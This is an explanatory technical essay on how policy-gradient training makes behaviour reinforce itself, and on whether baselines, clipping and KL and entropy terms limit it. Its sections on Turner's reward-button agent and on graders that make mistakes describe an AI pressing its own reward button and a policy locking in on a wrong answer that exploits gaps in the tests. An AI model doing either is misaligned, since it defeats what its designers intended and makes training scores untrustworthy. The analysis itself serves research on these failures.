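# Baselines, reward saturation, KL penalties and entropy bonuses as limits on self-reinforcing behaviour in policy-gradient training

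## The training rule and the worry about runaway reinforcement

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For language models, developers most often use a branch of reinforcement learning called policy-gradient methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after pretraining, Lambert names REINFORCE, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the three central policy-gradient methods.

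All three run the same loop. The model produces an answer, a scoring system rates it, an update makes that answer more or less probable, and the model draws its next answers from the changed probabilities. An answer that scores well therefore comes up more often, and can be reinforced again each time. Four common features of training look as if they might limit this growth: subtracting a baseline from the reward, the fading of the update once every answer earns the same reward, a penalty for departing from an earlier copy of the model, and a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Working out whether they do requires the exact form of the training rule.

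### The update

In a simple example, a model faces one question with three possible answers. Answer A is correct and complete and earns a reward of 1. Answer B is half right and earns 0.6. Answer C is wrong and earns 0. Before training, the model gives A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. Training adjusts this probability distribution over answers, which is called the *policy* and written π.

The model does not hold these percentages directly. It computes a score for each answer, called a *logit* and written z, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

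π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all answers b

Logits of 0 for A, 1.79 for B and 1.10 for C give the 10%, 60% and 30% above. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding five to all three leaves them unchanged. The model answers by *sampling*, which means drawing one answer at random according to these probabilities.

A real language model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a new softmax over its whole vocabulary for each token, and the probability of the answer is the product of the token probabilities. Lambert notes that many implementations still treat the complete answer as a single action, so the three-answer model is closer to practice than it looks. However, it leaves out the network by giving each answer its own logit, whereas in a language model the same weights produce the logits for every prompt.

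REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, comes from Williams. After the model has sampled an answer a and received a reward r, the rule changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a)

The learning rate α is positive and sets the step size. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes answer a more probable. The number b is the *baseline*, discussed in the next paragraphs. If the parameters are the three logits, the logit of the sampled answer moves by α(r − b)(1 − π(a)), and the logit of every other answer k moves by −α(r − b)π(k).

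Suppose the model samples B, with b at zero and α at 1. This step is far larger than anyone would use in practice, but it makes the changes easy to see. The logit of B rises by 0.24, while the logits of A and C fall by 0.06 and 0.18. The new probabilities are about 69% for B, 23% for C and 8.5% for A. The best answer has become less likely only because the model didn't happen to sample it.

A baseline is a number the trainer subtracts from the reward before the update, and it must not depend on which answer the model sampled. The simplest baselines are averages of recent rewards, while PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. Lambert explains that the usual purpose is to reduce noise in the updates. Reward minus baseline is the *advantage*, usually read as how much better an answer did than expected. The expected reward of the starting policy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.46.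 With that as the baseline, A has an advantage of 0.54, B of 0.14 and C of −0.46. Sampling C now makes C less likely, whereas without a baseline it would have changed nothing.

GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced, gets its baseline from a group. The model samples several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i receives the score

(r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

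If a group of four consists of one A, two Bs and one C, the mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the A a score of 1.26, each B 0.14 and the C −1.54. Some variants skip the division. The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it does not strictly meet the requirement that a baseline be independent of the sampled answer. Lambert shows that this does little harm when there is no division, because the result differs only by a constant factor from the strictly independent version, which averages the rewards of the *other* answers in the group.

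### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two of the candidate brakes depend on a number that describes the policy as a whole. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. After the single step on B above it is about 0.017, and if training moved all probability onto A it would be ln 10, or about 2.3. A *KL penalty* subtracts β times this quantity from what training maximises, so β sets the penalty's strength. PPO and REINFORCE setups traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO includes it as a separate term in the objective. According to Lambert, many setups that train models to reason on checkable problems have switched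 it off, so a given training run may have no KL penalty to limit self-reinforcement.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy is, with no reference model involved:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a)

Entropy in this example is highest when the three answers are equally likely, at ln 3 or about 1.10. The starting policy has an entropy of 0.90, the step on B lowers it to 0.80, and a policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. An *entropy bonus* adds τ times the entropy to the objective that training maximises.

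### Where the worry comes from

In AI alignment research, the worry that reinforcement might feed on itself has developed largely through shard theory, an account of how rewards shape what an agent comes to value. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in 2022, first for human brains. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In this theory, values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and particular contexts activate. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre fires and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time, a friendship shard forms.

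Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) applies this picture to deep reinforcement learning and makes the feedback explicit. In its example, a baby gets a lollipop into its mouth largely by accident. The computations active just beforehand become more likely to fire the next time the baby sees something red and round. If the success wasn't just luck, those computations lead to more lollipops and gain "yet more staying power" from each. Random twitches that happened to precede the first lollipop are strengthened too, but they don't reliably lead to another, so their gains don't accumulate. Learning depends on this kind of selection, but it also makes a shard's strength depend on how much reward the shard has already brought about.

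Behaviour can reinforce itself through two loops, and the three-answer model contains only the first. In this sampling loop, a more probable answer is sampled more often and so receives more updates. The second loop involves the environment, where a behaviour brings the agent into situations in which the same behaviour earns reward again. Turner's *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* calls such shards "self-chaining". A baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of it, then to turn towards juice nearby, and later to make its way to juice farther off. Each new habit leads to situations where the baby can use the earlier ones. Udell treats this influence over future observations as what separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where the model's outputs don't affect which inputs it receives next.

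The worry is most serious where the reward itself can go wrong. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes an agent that learns to put away rubbish because a human presses a reward button whenever it does. If the agent presses the button itself while exploring early in training, the update makes it more likely to do so again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do. He expects that an agent that cares about tidying will then decline to retrain itself into something else. Udell similarly argues that most people avoid heroin because they can foresee what that much reinforcement would do to their other values. Both arguments rely on the agent's foresight rather than the training rule to limit reinforcement, so they offer no protection for an agent too simple to have foresight. Turner and Einhorn later criticised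 the rule itself, arguing that the usual way of computing advantages lets a single action receive unlimited reinforcement.

Shard theory's account of how policy-gradient updates affect *actions* is close to the mathematics, since a positive advantage moves the parameters in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. Its account of the *computations* inside the network goes further than the mathematics does. According to LessWrong's *Shard Theory* entry, the circuits behind a successful shard become more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. Turner's essay originally made a similar general claim about policy gradients, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that claim as "not true in general" and replaced it with the narrower one that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Udell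 thinks the whole programme probably won't succeed. The worry about runaway reinforcement remains even without shard theory, because the sampling loop involves only probabilities and rewards, and we can ask whether it has a limit without assuming that shards exist.

### Three things that "runaway" can mean

People who worry about runaway reinforcement may have different outcomes in mind, and a limit that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another.

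*Concentration* means that nearly all probability moves onto one answer. In the example, the model would give A, or B, or C almost every time. The algorithm is supposed to concentrate on A, because a policy-gradient method maximises expected reward. When one answer earns more than every other, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that answer. Convergence theorems state conditions under which a learning algorithm is sure to end at such a policy, and theorists count that as success. (Turner doubts that the conditions hold for agents in the real world, which can't try everything.) If two answers tie for best, concentrating on one of them loses no reward but reduces variety, and whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for.

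*Unbounded logits* are a separate concern, because logits can keep growing after the model's answers have almost stopped changing. If the leading answer's logit is 10 above each of the other two, the model gives one of the others about once in 11,000 answers. If the gap is 20, it does so about once in 240 million. The two policies would be hard to tell apart from their answers, but in the second case training would have to close twice the gap before the model's usual answer changed. Softmax gives an answer a probability of exactly 100% only when the gap is infinite, so a training rule whose optimum is certainty can't reach it with finite logits. Limiting the logits to finite values, however, permanently leaves some probability on worse answers.

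*Lock-in* occurs when the policy concentrates on the wrong answer, which can happen in two ways. First, the policy may settle on B although A earns more, so the algorithm fails to maximize reward. This is a clear risk because the model initially samples B six times as often as A. Second, the policy may settle on the answer that earns the most when the reward does not measure what its designers wanted. If the scoring system had mistakenly given C a reward of 2, concentrating on C would maximize reward but still produce the wrong answer. More exploration would help against the first kind of lock-in but would, if anything, speed up the second.

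### What a brake could do

A brake on this growth might slow it, stop it at a finite point or reverse it.

Slowing training is the weakest of these. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given policy, but doesn't change where training ends up. PPO's clipping has a similar effect. With the clipping parameter set at 0.2, a sampled answer with a positive advantage is not reinforced further once its probability exceeds 1.2 times what it was when the model generated the batch. But a trainer commonly takes only one to four gradient steps on a batch before generating a new one from the updated model, and the limit is then reset to 1.2 times the new probability. B's probability could rise from 60% to about 72% on one batch and to about 86% on the next.

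To stop growth at a finite point, a brake has to make the average update zero at some policy short of certainty. Shrinking the updates isn't enough, because their sum can still grow without limit. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have this property, whereas steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. If a candidate brake works by making updates smaller, we therefore have to calculate how quickly they shrink to know whether it limits growth.

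Reversal is a stricter requirement still, because the brake must lower a probability that has already grown too high. One test is to start from a policy that has locked in on B, with a logit gap of 10, and see whether further training brings A back. A brake that only makes the updates fade would leave this policy where it is. A brake that acts only through sampled answers would have very little to act on, because the model now gives A about once in 22,000 tries.

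## How growth feeds on itself

Each update depends on which answer the model sampled, but the direction of training over many updates depends on the average update, which has a short formula for a softmax policy.

### The average update

Under REINFORCE, the logit of an answer a moves whether the model samples a itself or another answer. Weighting each possible change by its probability and adding them up gives

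average change in z(a) = α · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's mean reward. The baseline b cancels out of the average, although it still matters for individual updates, as the next section explains.

The term in brackets sets the direction, so the logits of answers that earn more than the mean reward rise and those of answers that earn less fall. The factor π(a) creates the feedback. If two answers earn the same reward and the model gives one of them ten times as often, that answer's logit moves ten times as fast. The term in brackets also shrinks as an answer takes over, because the mean reward approaches that answer's reward. Growth therefore speeds up at first and slows down later.

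### Two equally good answers

Suppose a question has two correct answers, D and E, which both earn 1, and a wrong answer F, which earns 0. The model gives D 50% of the time, E 20% and F 30%, so the mean reward is 0.7. With α at 1, the average logit changes are

- D: 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15
- E: 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06
- F: 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21

D and E are equally good, but D's logit rises two and a half times as much. After this step the probabilities are about 56%, 20.5% and 23.5%. Both correct answers have become more common, and the ratio of D's probability to E's has risen from 2.5 to about 2.7.

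A lemma in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows how this ends. Let v(a) = exp(−z(a)), which falls as the logit rises. When steps are small, v(a) changes at the rate −α(r(a) − r̄)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z) over all answers. Z and r̄ are the same for every answer, so the difference between the v's of two answers with equal rewards stays constant. If the logits start at the logarithms of the probabilities, v is 2 for D and 5 for E, a difference of 3. Training pushes D's v towards zero, so D's logit grows without limit. E's v can fall only to 3, so its logit rises from −1.61 and levels off at −1.10, while D's probability approaches 1.

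Following the formula forward gives roughly these figures:

| Average updates (α = 1) | D (correct) | E (correct) | F (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 7 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 28 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 590 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |

E peaks at about 20.5% and then declines, even though it earns full reward every time the model gives it. The decline is slow because once F is nearly gone, the mean reward is close to 1 and the updates are small.

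The reward does not require this, because expected reward here is the combined probability of D and E, however they share it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove more generally that when rewards are 0 or 1, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers is equally optimal, whether it uses one of them or all.

The *natural policy gradient* confirms that the update rule is responsible. It pursues the same expected reward but measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, where the ordinary gradient measures how far the logits move. In mathematical terms, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the matrix diag(π) − ππᵀ. The average update above happens to be that same matrix multiplied by the list of rewards, so the two cancel and leave

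change in z(a) = α · r(a)

plus a constant that is the same for all answers and has no effect on the probabilities. The factor π(a) has gone. D and E now rise by the same amount, D stays 2.5 times as common as E throughout, and the policy ends at 71% D and 29% E. A trainer can't easily make this switch, because the exact natural gradient needs the reward of every possible answer. Estimating it from samples means dividing each update by the probability of the sampled answer, so an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries would get a step a thousand times as large.

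### Growth that slows down but doesn't stop

With only two answers, one better than the other by a reward gap Δ, the formula can be solved outright. If the better answer has probability p, its logit rises by αΔp(1 − p) per average update and the other falls by the same amount. The gap g between them therefore grows by 2αΔp(1 − p). Once the better answer dominates, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−g), so

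dg/dt ≈ 2αΔ · e^(−g), which gives g ≈ ln(2αΔt)

and the probability of the losing answer is about 1/(2αΔt).

With α at 0.1, Δ at 1 and an even start, the losing answer drops to 1% after about 540 updates, to 0.1% after about 5,060 and to 0.01% after about 50,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds 2.3 to the logit gap, because the gap grows by about 1/t at step t. These steps add up without limit, so ordinary policy-gradient training slows the growth of logits but never stops it.

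Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, extend the result to any number of answers with a single best one. They prove upper and lower bounds showing that the shortfall from the maximum reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They also prove that the average update always reaches the best answer eventually, and so can't lock in permanently on a worse one, if the starting logits are finite, the rewards are positive and the steps aren't too large.

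The best answer can take a very long time to win, though. Suppose a model has only answers A and B from the first example, with rewards of 1 and 0.6, and B's logit starts ahead by 10. With α at 0.1, average updates take about 275,000 steps to bring A to 50%, then only about 1,350 more to bring it to 99%. Nearly all the delay comes from the factor π(A), which is tiny at the start. Adding more answers can make the delay much longer. Wang and colleagues show that when the best of K answers starts with a small probability x, training can stay near worse policies for a number of steps that grows like (1/x)^(K−1). For three answers and a 1% start, that is on the order of 10,000 steps.

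The proposed remedy is to keep sampling from an old copy of the policy for about 1/x gradient steps before refreshing it. This interrupts the loop because answers that have just gained probability aren't immediately sampled more often, and the number of steps needed falls to the order of (1/x) · ln(1/x). All these results describe exact averages, however, and a finite batch from a model that gives A once in 22,000 tries will usually contain no A.

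### GRPO and natural selection

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of analysis to GRPO. They group a model's possible answers to a prompt into "modes", recurring approaches such as a standard way of solving a problem, and treat each mode as one action with its own logit. They then derive the average path of the modes' probabilities when steps are small.

The path resembles the *replicator equation*, which biologists and game theorists use to describe natural selection:

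dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · (f(a) − f̄)

Here f(a) is the fitness of type a and f̄ is the average fitness, so types that are fitter than average become more common. In the textbook version, fitness is fixed and two equally fit types keep the same ratio. Under GRPO, the fitness of an answer is its advantage relative to the average, multiplied by an extra factor of its own probability, so being common makes an answer fitter. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures* draws the same distinction for the ordinary softmax gradient, which is close to the replicator equation but matches it only when replaced by the natural gradient.

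Rad and colleagues find that the approach with the largest initial share of correct answers always ends up accounting for all of them. If y(i) is the share of correct answers that use approach i, an approach gains share when y(i) is larger than the sum of all the squared shares, and loses share when y(i) is smaller. In the example, D has 71% of the correct answers and E has 29%. The squares sum to 0.59, so D gains and E loses. Approaches that start with exactly equal shares stay equal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the shares shift but not which approach takes over.

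The same factor has the opposite effect among wrong answers. A wrong answer's logit falls in proportion to its probability, so the most common mistake shrinks fastest and the mistakes become more equally likely. This makes them harder to remove, because training has to push down many mistakes that it seldom samples.

Rad and colleagues compare "GRPO" with "GRPO with KL regularization" and give the latter the ordinary replicator equation, in which equally good answers keep their ratio. The KL divergence in this comparison is measured from the current policy, the one just before the update. It restricts how far a single step can go, and in the limit of small steps it turns the update into the natural gradient. It doesn't tie the policy to a reference model as the usual KL penalty does, so the comparison doesn't show that the usual penalty prevents winner-take-all outcomes. Rad and colleagues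 treat that penalty separately, and its effect on the final policy needs its own derivation.

### Graders that make mistakes

The main purpose of Rad and colleagues' analysis is to find out how much error in the scoring system training can tolerate. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The direction of the average update depends only on these averages, so training moves the same way as it would with a perfect grader, but with a gap of 0.7 in place of 1. Rad and colleagues call this gap J:

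J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

When J is positive, the total probability of wrong answers falls towards zero, and noise in the grader changes only how fast this happens. When J is zero, the average update leaves the probabilities unchanged. When J is negative, the grader passes wrong answers more often than correct ones, so the total probability of wrong answers rises towards one during training.

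They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems with unit tests, groups of eight answers, and no KL penalty. To imitate a bad grader, they randomly flipped test results with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

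| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, though only one setting lies below it. Rad and colleagues note that overlong answers, which automatically score zero, may have pushed the true J lower. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean graders end at the same accuracy. The two settings with J at 0.3 also fit the theory less well than Rad and colleagues claim. They take the difference between the two as support for their predictions about late training, but under those predictions the grader with no false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The equation for early training fits better, because when most answers are wrong,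 a grader that never passes a wrong one produces rewards with a smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the updates larger.

A positive J also doesn't guarantee that training will favour correct answers, because the analysis assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Real graders tend to pass some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers, rejects nearly all wrong ones, and always passes one wrong answer that exploits a gap in its tests. J is high at the start because the policy rarely gives that answer. But that answer earns an average reward of 1, while correct answers earn 0.9, so by the formula for the average update the policy eventually locks in on the wrong answer.

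### Random drift

The average update keeps two equally likely correct answers equally likely, but training uses samples. Suppose D and E are the only correct answers, both are equally likely, and a group of eight samples contains six correct answers. The chance that the group contains three of each is 31%. Otherwise, one gets more reinforcement than the other by luck.

Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift. In a small population, a gene variant with no effect on survival still becomes more or less common by chance, and it can vanish or replace all its rivals. Drift is slower in larger populations. It is also slower in larger groups, because the random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group halves them. But under the softmax update, an answer that gets ahead by chance then gains a systematic advantage from being common, whereas a neutral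 gene variant that has drifted to 60% is still no more likely to gain than to lose in the next generation.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, attribute the loss of diversity entirely to drift. They assume that training follows the natural gradient, in which case GRPO keeps the ratio between correct answers fixed on average and only sampling noise can reduce diversity. In their simulation with 12 possible answers, the policy typically settled on one approach after about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, and hadn't done so by step 5,000 with batches of 64. This is consistent with drift, but drift may not be the only cause, because the version of GRPO in their simulation that samples groups updates the logits by the ordinary gradient, which also gives more common answers a systematic advantage. Rad and colleagues' account is correct for a policy with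 one logit per answer. A language model's answers share the same weights, so neither account describes it exactly.

Lochab and colleagues tested both effects in a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, five times from each starting point. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the one that started ahead came to dominate in all five runs from each ratio. When the three started level, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance. The first did so in three runs and the others in one each. Five runs per setting is a small sample, but the results match the formula's prediction that feedback amplifies an existing lead and drift creates one when the outputs start level.

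Another simulation shows that the loss is hard to reverse. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) built a policy with 300 possible responses, including two sets that represented different correct approaches. Even when the two approaches started with equal probability, their probabilities diverged, generally more with groups of 8 than with groups of 32. In a second experiment, they ran 900 trials with a KL penalty and various starting probabilities. In 832 of them, one approach fell below one expected sample per group within 1,000 steps. It rose back above that level in the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those trials, and in the typical run it kept shrinking almost to nothing.

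The figure of 832 overstates how often an approach disappears, because the threshold for a group of eight is 12.5% and the smaller approach started at only about 19% in some trials. The low recovery rate is more informative, though 200 steps is a short time to wait. An approach below this kind of threshold can still recover, since its softmax probability never reaches zero, but the model has to sample it by chance before it can be reinforced. Lochab and colleagues' description of the loss as irreversible is therefore not strictly correct.

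### Evidence from language models

Researchers can read every probability directly in these simulations. With language models, they usually rely on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training makes a model lose useful alternatives, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for larger k stagnates or falls.

The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Lochab and colleagues cite several studies that found it. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, GRPO raised the average pass@1 of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 20.9% to 24.8% across six sets of mathematics problems, and its pass@8 from 44.2% to 45.4%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, pass@8 barely changed, from 59.9% to 60.2%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared several models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, at one, five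 and ten attempts, and found no consistent loss of diversity. Where pass@k fell, pass@1 tended to fall too, which suggests worse training overall rather than a narrower range of good answers.

These findings count against a rapid, general collapse, but they provide little evidence about winner-take-all among equally rewarded answers. A model that could solve a problem in three ways and now always uses one of them still solves it, so its pass@k on that problem does not fall. Pass@k falls only where the surviving approach fails, or where the correct answer was already rare and training eliminated it. Ten attempts may also be too few to reveal the loss of answers that the model gave only occasionally.

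Changing the update rule tests more directly whether common answers crowd out equally good rare ones in real training. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO so that rare correct answers get a larger share of the reinforcement and common ones a smaller share, with the total unchanged. This works against the factor π(a). They tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the best cases, pass@64 was 10 percentage points higher than with the comparison methods on one set of competition problems, and the equations in correct solutions to the same problem were 45% more varied. Pass@1 stayed competitive. The result fits the claim about crowding out, though a rule that rewards rarity would probably increase variety even in a model that had lost none.

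## Subtracting a baseline

In the formula for the average update, the baseline b cancelled out. The reason takes two lines. The part of the expected update that involves b is

Σ π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a)

= b · ∇ Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first line holds because π(a) times the gradient of log π(a) equals the gradient of π(a), and the second because the probabilities always sum to 1. The proof assumes that b is the same whichever answer the model draws, and that the model draws its answers from π. It doesn't assume that each answer has its own logit, so it also covers a language model whose answers share weights.

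All the results derived from averages in the last section therefore hold with any baseline. D still outgrows E, and logits still grow logarithmically with training time. A baseline can limit runaway reinforcement only through its effect on updates from individual samples.

### What happens on a single draw

Suppose a model gives two answers, D and E, equally often, and both earn a reward of 1. With no baseline and α at 1, drawing D raises D's logit by 0.5 and lowers E's by 0.5, so D's probability rises from 50% to 73%. Drawing E would raise E's probability by the same amount. The update therefore strengthens whichever answer the model happens to draw, even though both earn the same reward.

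With a baseline of 1, both answers have an advantage of zero, so their probabilities don't change. With a baseline of 2, both have an advantage of −1, and drawing D lowers its probability to 27%.

With all three baselines, the average change in logits is zero. Without a baseline, once D is at 73%, the next draw is probably D again, which raises it to 82%, but there is a 27% chance of drawing E, which lowers D to 39%. In logits, the frequent small increases and the rarer large decreases cancel exactly on average. The typical step size is 2α√(p(1 − p)), where p is D's probability, and it shrinks as either answer takes over. The policy therefore changes quickly when the two answers are about equally likely and slowly when one dominates, so sampling noise alone can concentrate it on one answer.

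A baseline of 1 removes this noise completely only because every answer earns 1. If the model also gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, the mean reward is 0.7, and using that as the baseline leaves each draw of D or E with an advantage of 0.3. The random steps are then 30% as large as they would be without a baseline.

### Committal and non-committal baselines

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) calls a low baseline *committal*, because most rewards exceed it and the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, and a high baseline *non-committal*, because most rewards fall below it and the learner becomes less likely to do so. The paper studies the difference mainly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives that arm's reward. The examples with answers A, B and C are also bandit problems.

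Most of their results concern the natural policy gradient estimated from samples. When the learner draws arm a, that arm's logit moves by α(r − b)/π(a). Dividing by π(a) enlarges the updates to rare arms and keeps the updates to a dominant arm from fading as its probability approaches 1.

Chung and colleagues' simplest case has two arms that always give rewards of 1 and 0, with a fixed baseline of −1. Pulling the worse arm gives an advantage of 0 − (−1) = 1, so the update makes the learner more likely to pull it again. They ran this case 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. The learner settled on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

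Chung and colleagues prove that with any fixed negative baseline, there is a positive chance that the learner picks the worse arm forever, so these runs weren't just slow. Their lower bound on that chance depends strongly on the step size. If the learner initially picks the better arm with probability 27% and the baseline is −1, the chance is at least 55% with a step size of 1 and at least 1% with a step size of 0.1.

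A second experiment shows that noisier updates can't fully explain why a baseline of −1 fails, even though noise reduction is the usual justification for baselines. The variance of the sampled update is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b\*, so baselines half a unit above and half a unit below b\* produce equally noisy updates.

Chung and colleagues compared such pairs on three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner started with about 0.6% on the best arm, 12% on the second and 88% on the worst, and ran 15 times with each baseline:

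| Baseline | Where the runs ended |
|---|---|
| b\* − ½ | Quickly on a single arm, in some runs the 0.7 arm |
| b\* (least noise) | Some runs on the 0.7 arm |
| b\* + ½ | All on the best arm, though convergence can be slower |
| Mean reward of the current policy | All on the best arm, though convergence can be slow |

The first and third baselines have the same variance but opposite outcomes. The second has the lowest variance, but some runs using it still ended up on the wrong arm.

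The paper's main theorem confirms this last result, which came from 15 runs. On a bandit with these rewards, the minimum-variance baseline leads to a worse arm with positive probability, while a certain higher-variance baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline is a weighted average of the rewards in which rarely drawn arms can count heavily, so it can fall below 0.7. Each draw of the 0.7 arm then makes the policy more likely to choose it again.

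A baseline between the two highest rewards, such as 0.85, avoids this. It gives the three arms advantages of 0.15, −0.15 and −0.85, so every draw helps the best arm, either by reinforcing it or by making another arm less likely. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what rewards the best and second-best arms give, and that knowledge would make training largely unnecessary.

The size of the shift matters as well as its direction. In the two-armed problem, the minimum-variance baseline is one minus the probability of choosing the better arm. If this baseline is lowered by more than 1, the learner has a positive probability of converging to the worse arm. If it is shifted by less than 1 in either direction, the learner converges to the better arm. If it is raised by 1 or more, the probability of choosing the better arm gets arbitrarily close to 1, but Chung and colleagues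 don't prove that it stays there.

They also tested whether the effect appears when actions have later consequences. A simulated agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal worth 1, passing through rooms with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. Over 50 runs per baseline, lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster and tended to make the agent's final behaviour worse. With the baseline lowered by 1, the agent ended up unable to reach any goal in the time allowed. With high baselines, the agent earned more reward, but its policy stayed too non-committal to converge fully to the best route.

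Chung and colleagues trace the failures to the policy learning from its own samples. They fix this by sampling from a separate policy that keeps every arm reasonably likely, and correcting the updates for the difference between the two policies. The separate policy's smallest arm probability may shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. The learner then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, even a committal one, so a low baseline is dangerous only when the learner trains on samples from its own policy.

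### How fast a policy commits

The *value baseline* is the policy's mean reward. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, prove that with this baseline the sampled natural gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, and that noise reduction can't explain this convergence.

Their explanation rests on a quantity called the *committal rate*. Suppose that, through bad luck, the learner draws the same action at every step. Let x(t) be the combined probability of all the other actions after t draws. The committal rate is the largest power κ for which x(t) falls at least as fast as 1/t^κ. (Formally, it is the supremum of the powers for which t^κ · x(t) stays bounded.)

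The critical value is 1, because the chance that such a streak lasts forever is the product of 1 − x(t) over all its steps. If x(t) is 1/t² from the second step on, the product is 1/2, so half of all such streaks never end. If x(t) is 1/t, the chance that a streak lasts T steps is 1/T, which goes to zero, so every streak eventually ends. When x(t) falls faster than 1/t, the learner may therefore never try anything else again.

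Without a baseline, the natural gradient adds about αr to the logit of a dominant action at every draw. The logit grows in proportion to t and x(t), the probability left on the other actions, falls exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite. With the value baseline, a dominant action's advantage is small because the mean reward nearly equals the action's own reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the advantage is at most x(t). The steps therefore shrink as x(t) does, so x(t) falls no faster than 1/t and the committal rate is 1.

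In the earlier test of reversal, B earns 0.6 and leads A by a logit gap of 10, so A's probability is one in 22,000. Under the natural gradient with α at 0.1 and no baseline, every draw of B widens the gap by 0.06. A's probability shrinks so quickly that the chance of ever drawing A again is about 0.08%.

With the value baseline, the mean reward is slightly above 0.6 because the policy still occasionally draws A. B's advantage is therefore slightly negative, so each draw of B weakens B a little. The model draws A after about 22,000 tries on average. The natural gradient divides by A's probability, so that single draw raises A's logit by about 880, and the policy switches to A at once.

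The jump of 880 also shows why variance can't explain the result. The value baseline guarantees that the policy learns the best action, even though it leaves the variance of the update unbounded. The largest term in the update's mean squared size is the rare action's squared advantage divided by its probability. For A, this term is about 3,500 with the value baseline and about 22,000 without one, and both figures grow without limit as A becomes rarer.

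When each action's reward is fixed, these huge jumps do no harm, because every update maintains or raises the expected reward. When rewards are noisy, one unlucky reward could cause a huge jump in the wrong direction. For that case, Mei and colleagues use a step size proportional to the sampled action's probability and to the size of its true advantage. The probability cancels the division by π(a), but calculating the true advantage requires knowing the true mean rewards. With this step size, the expected shortfall from the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

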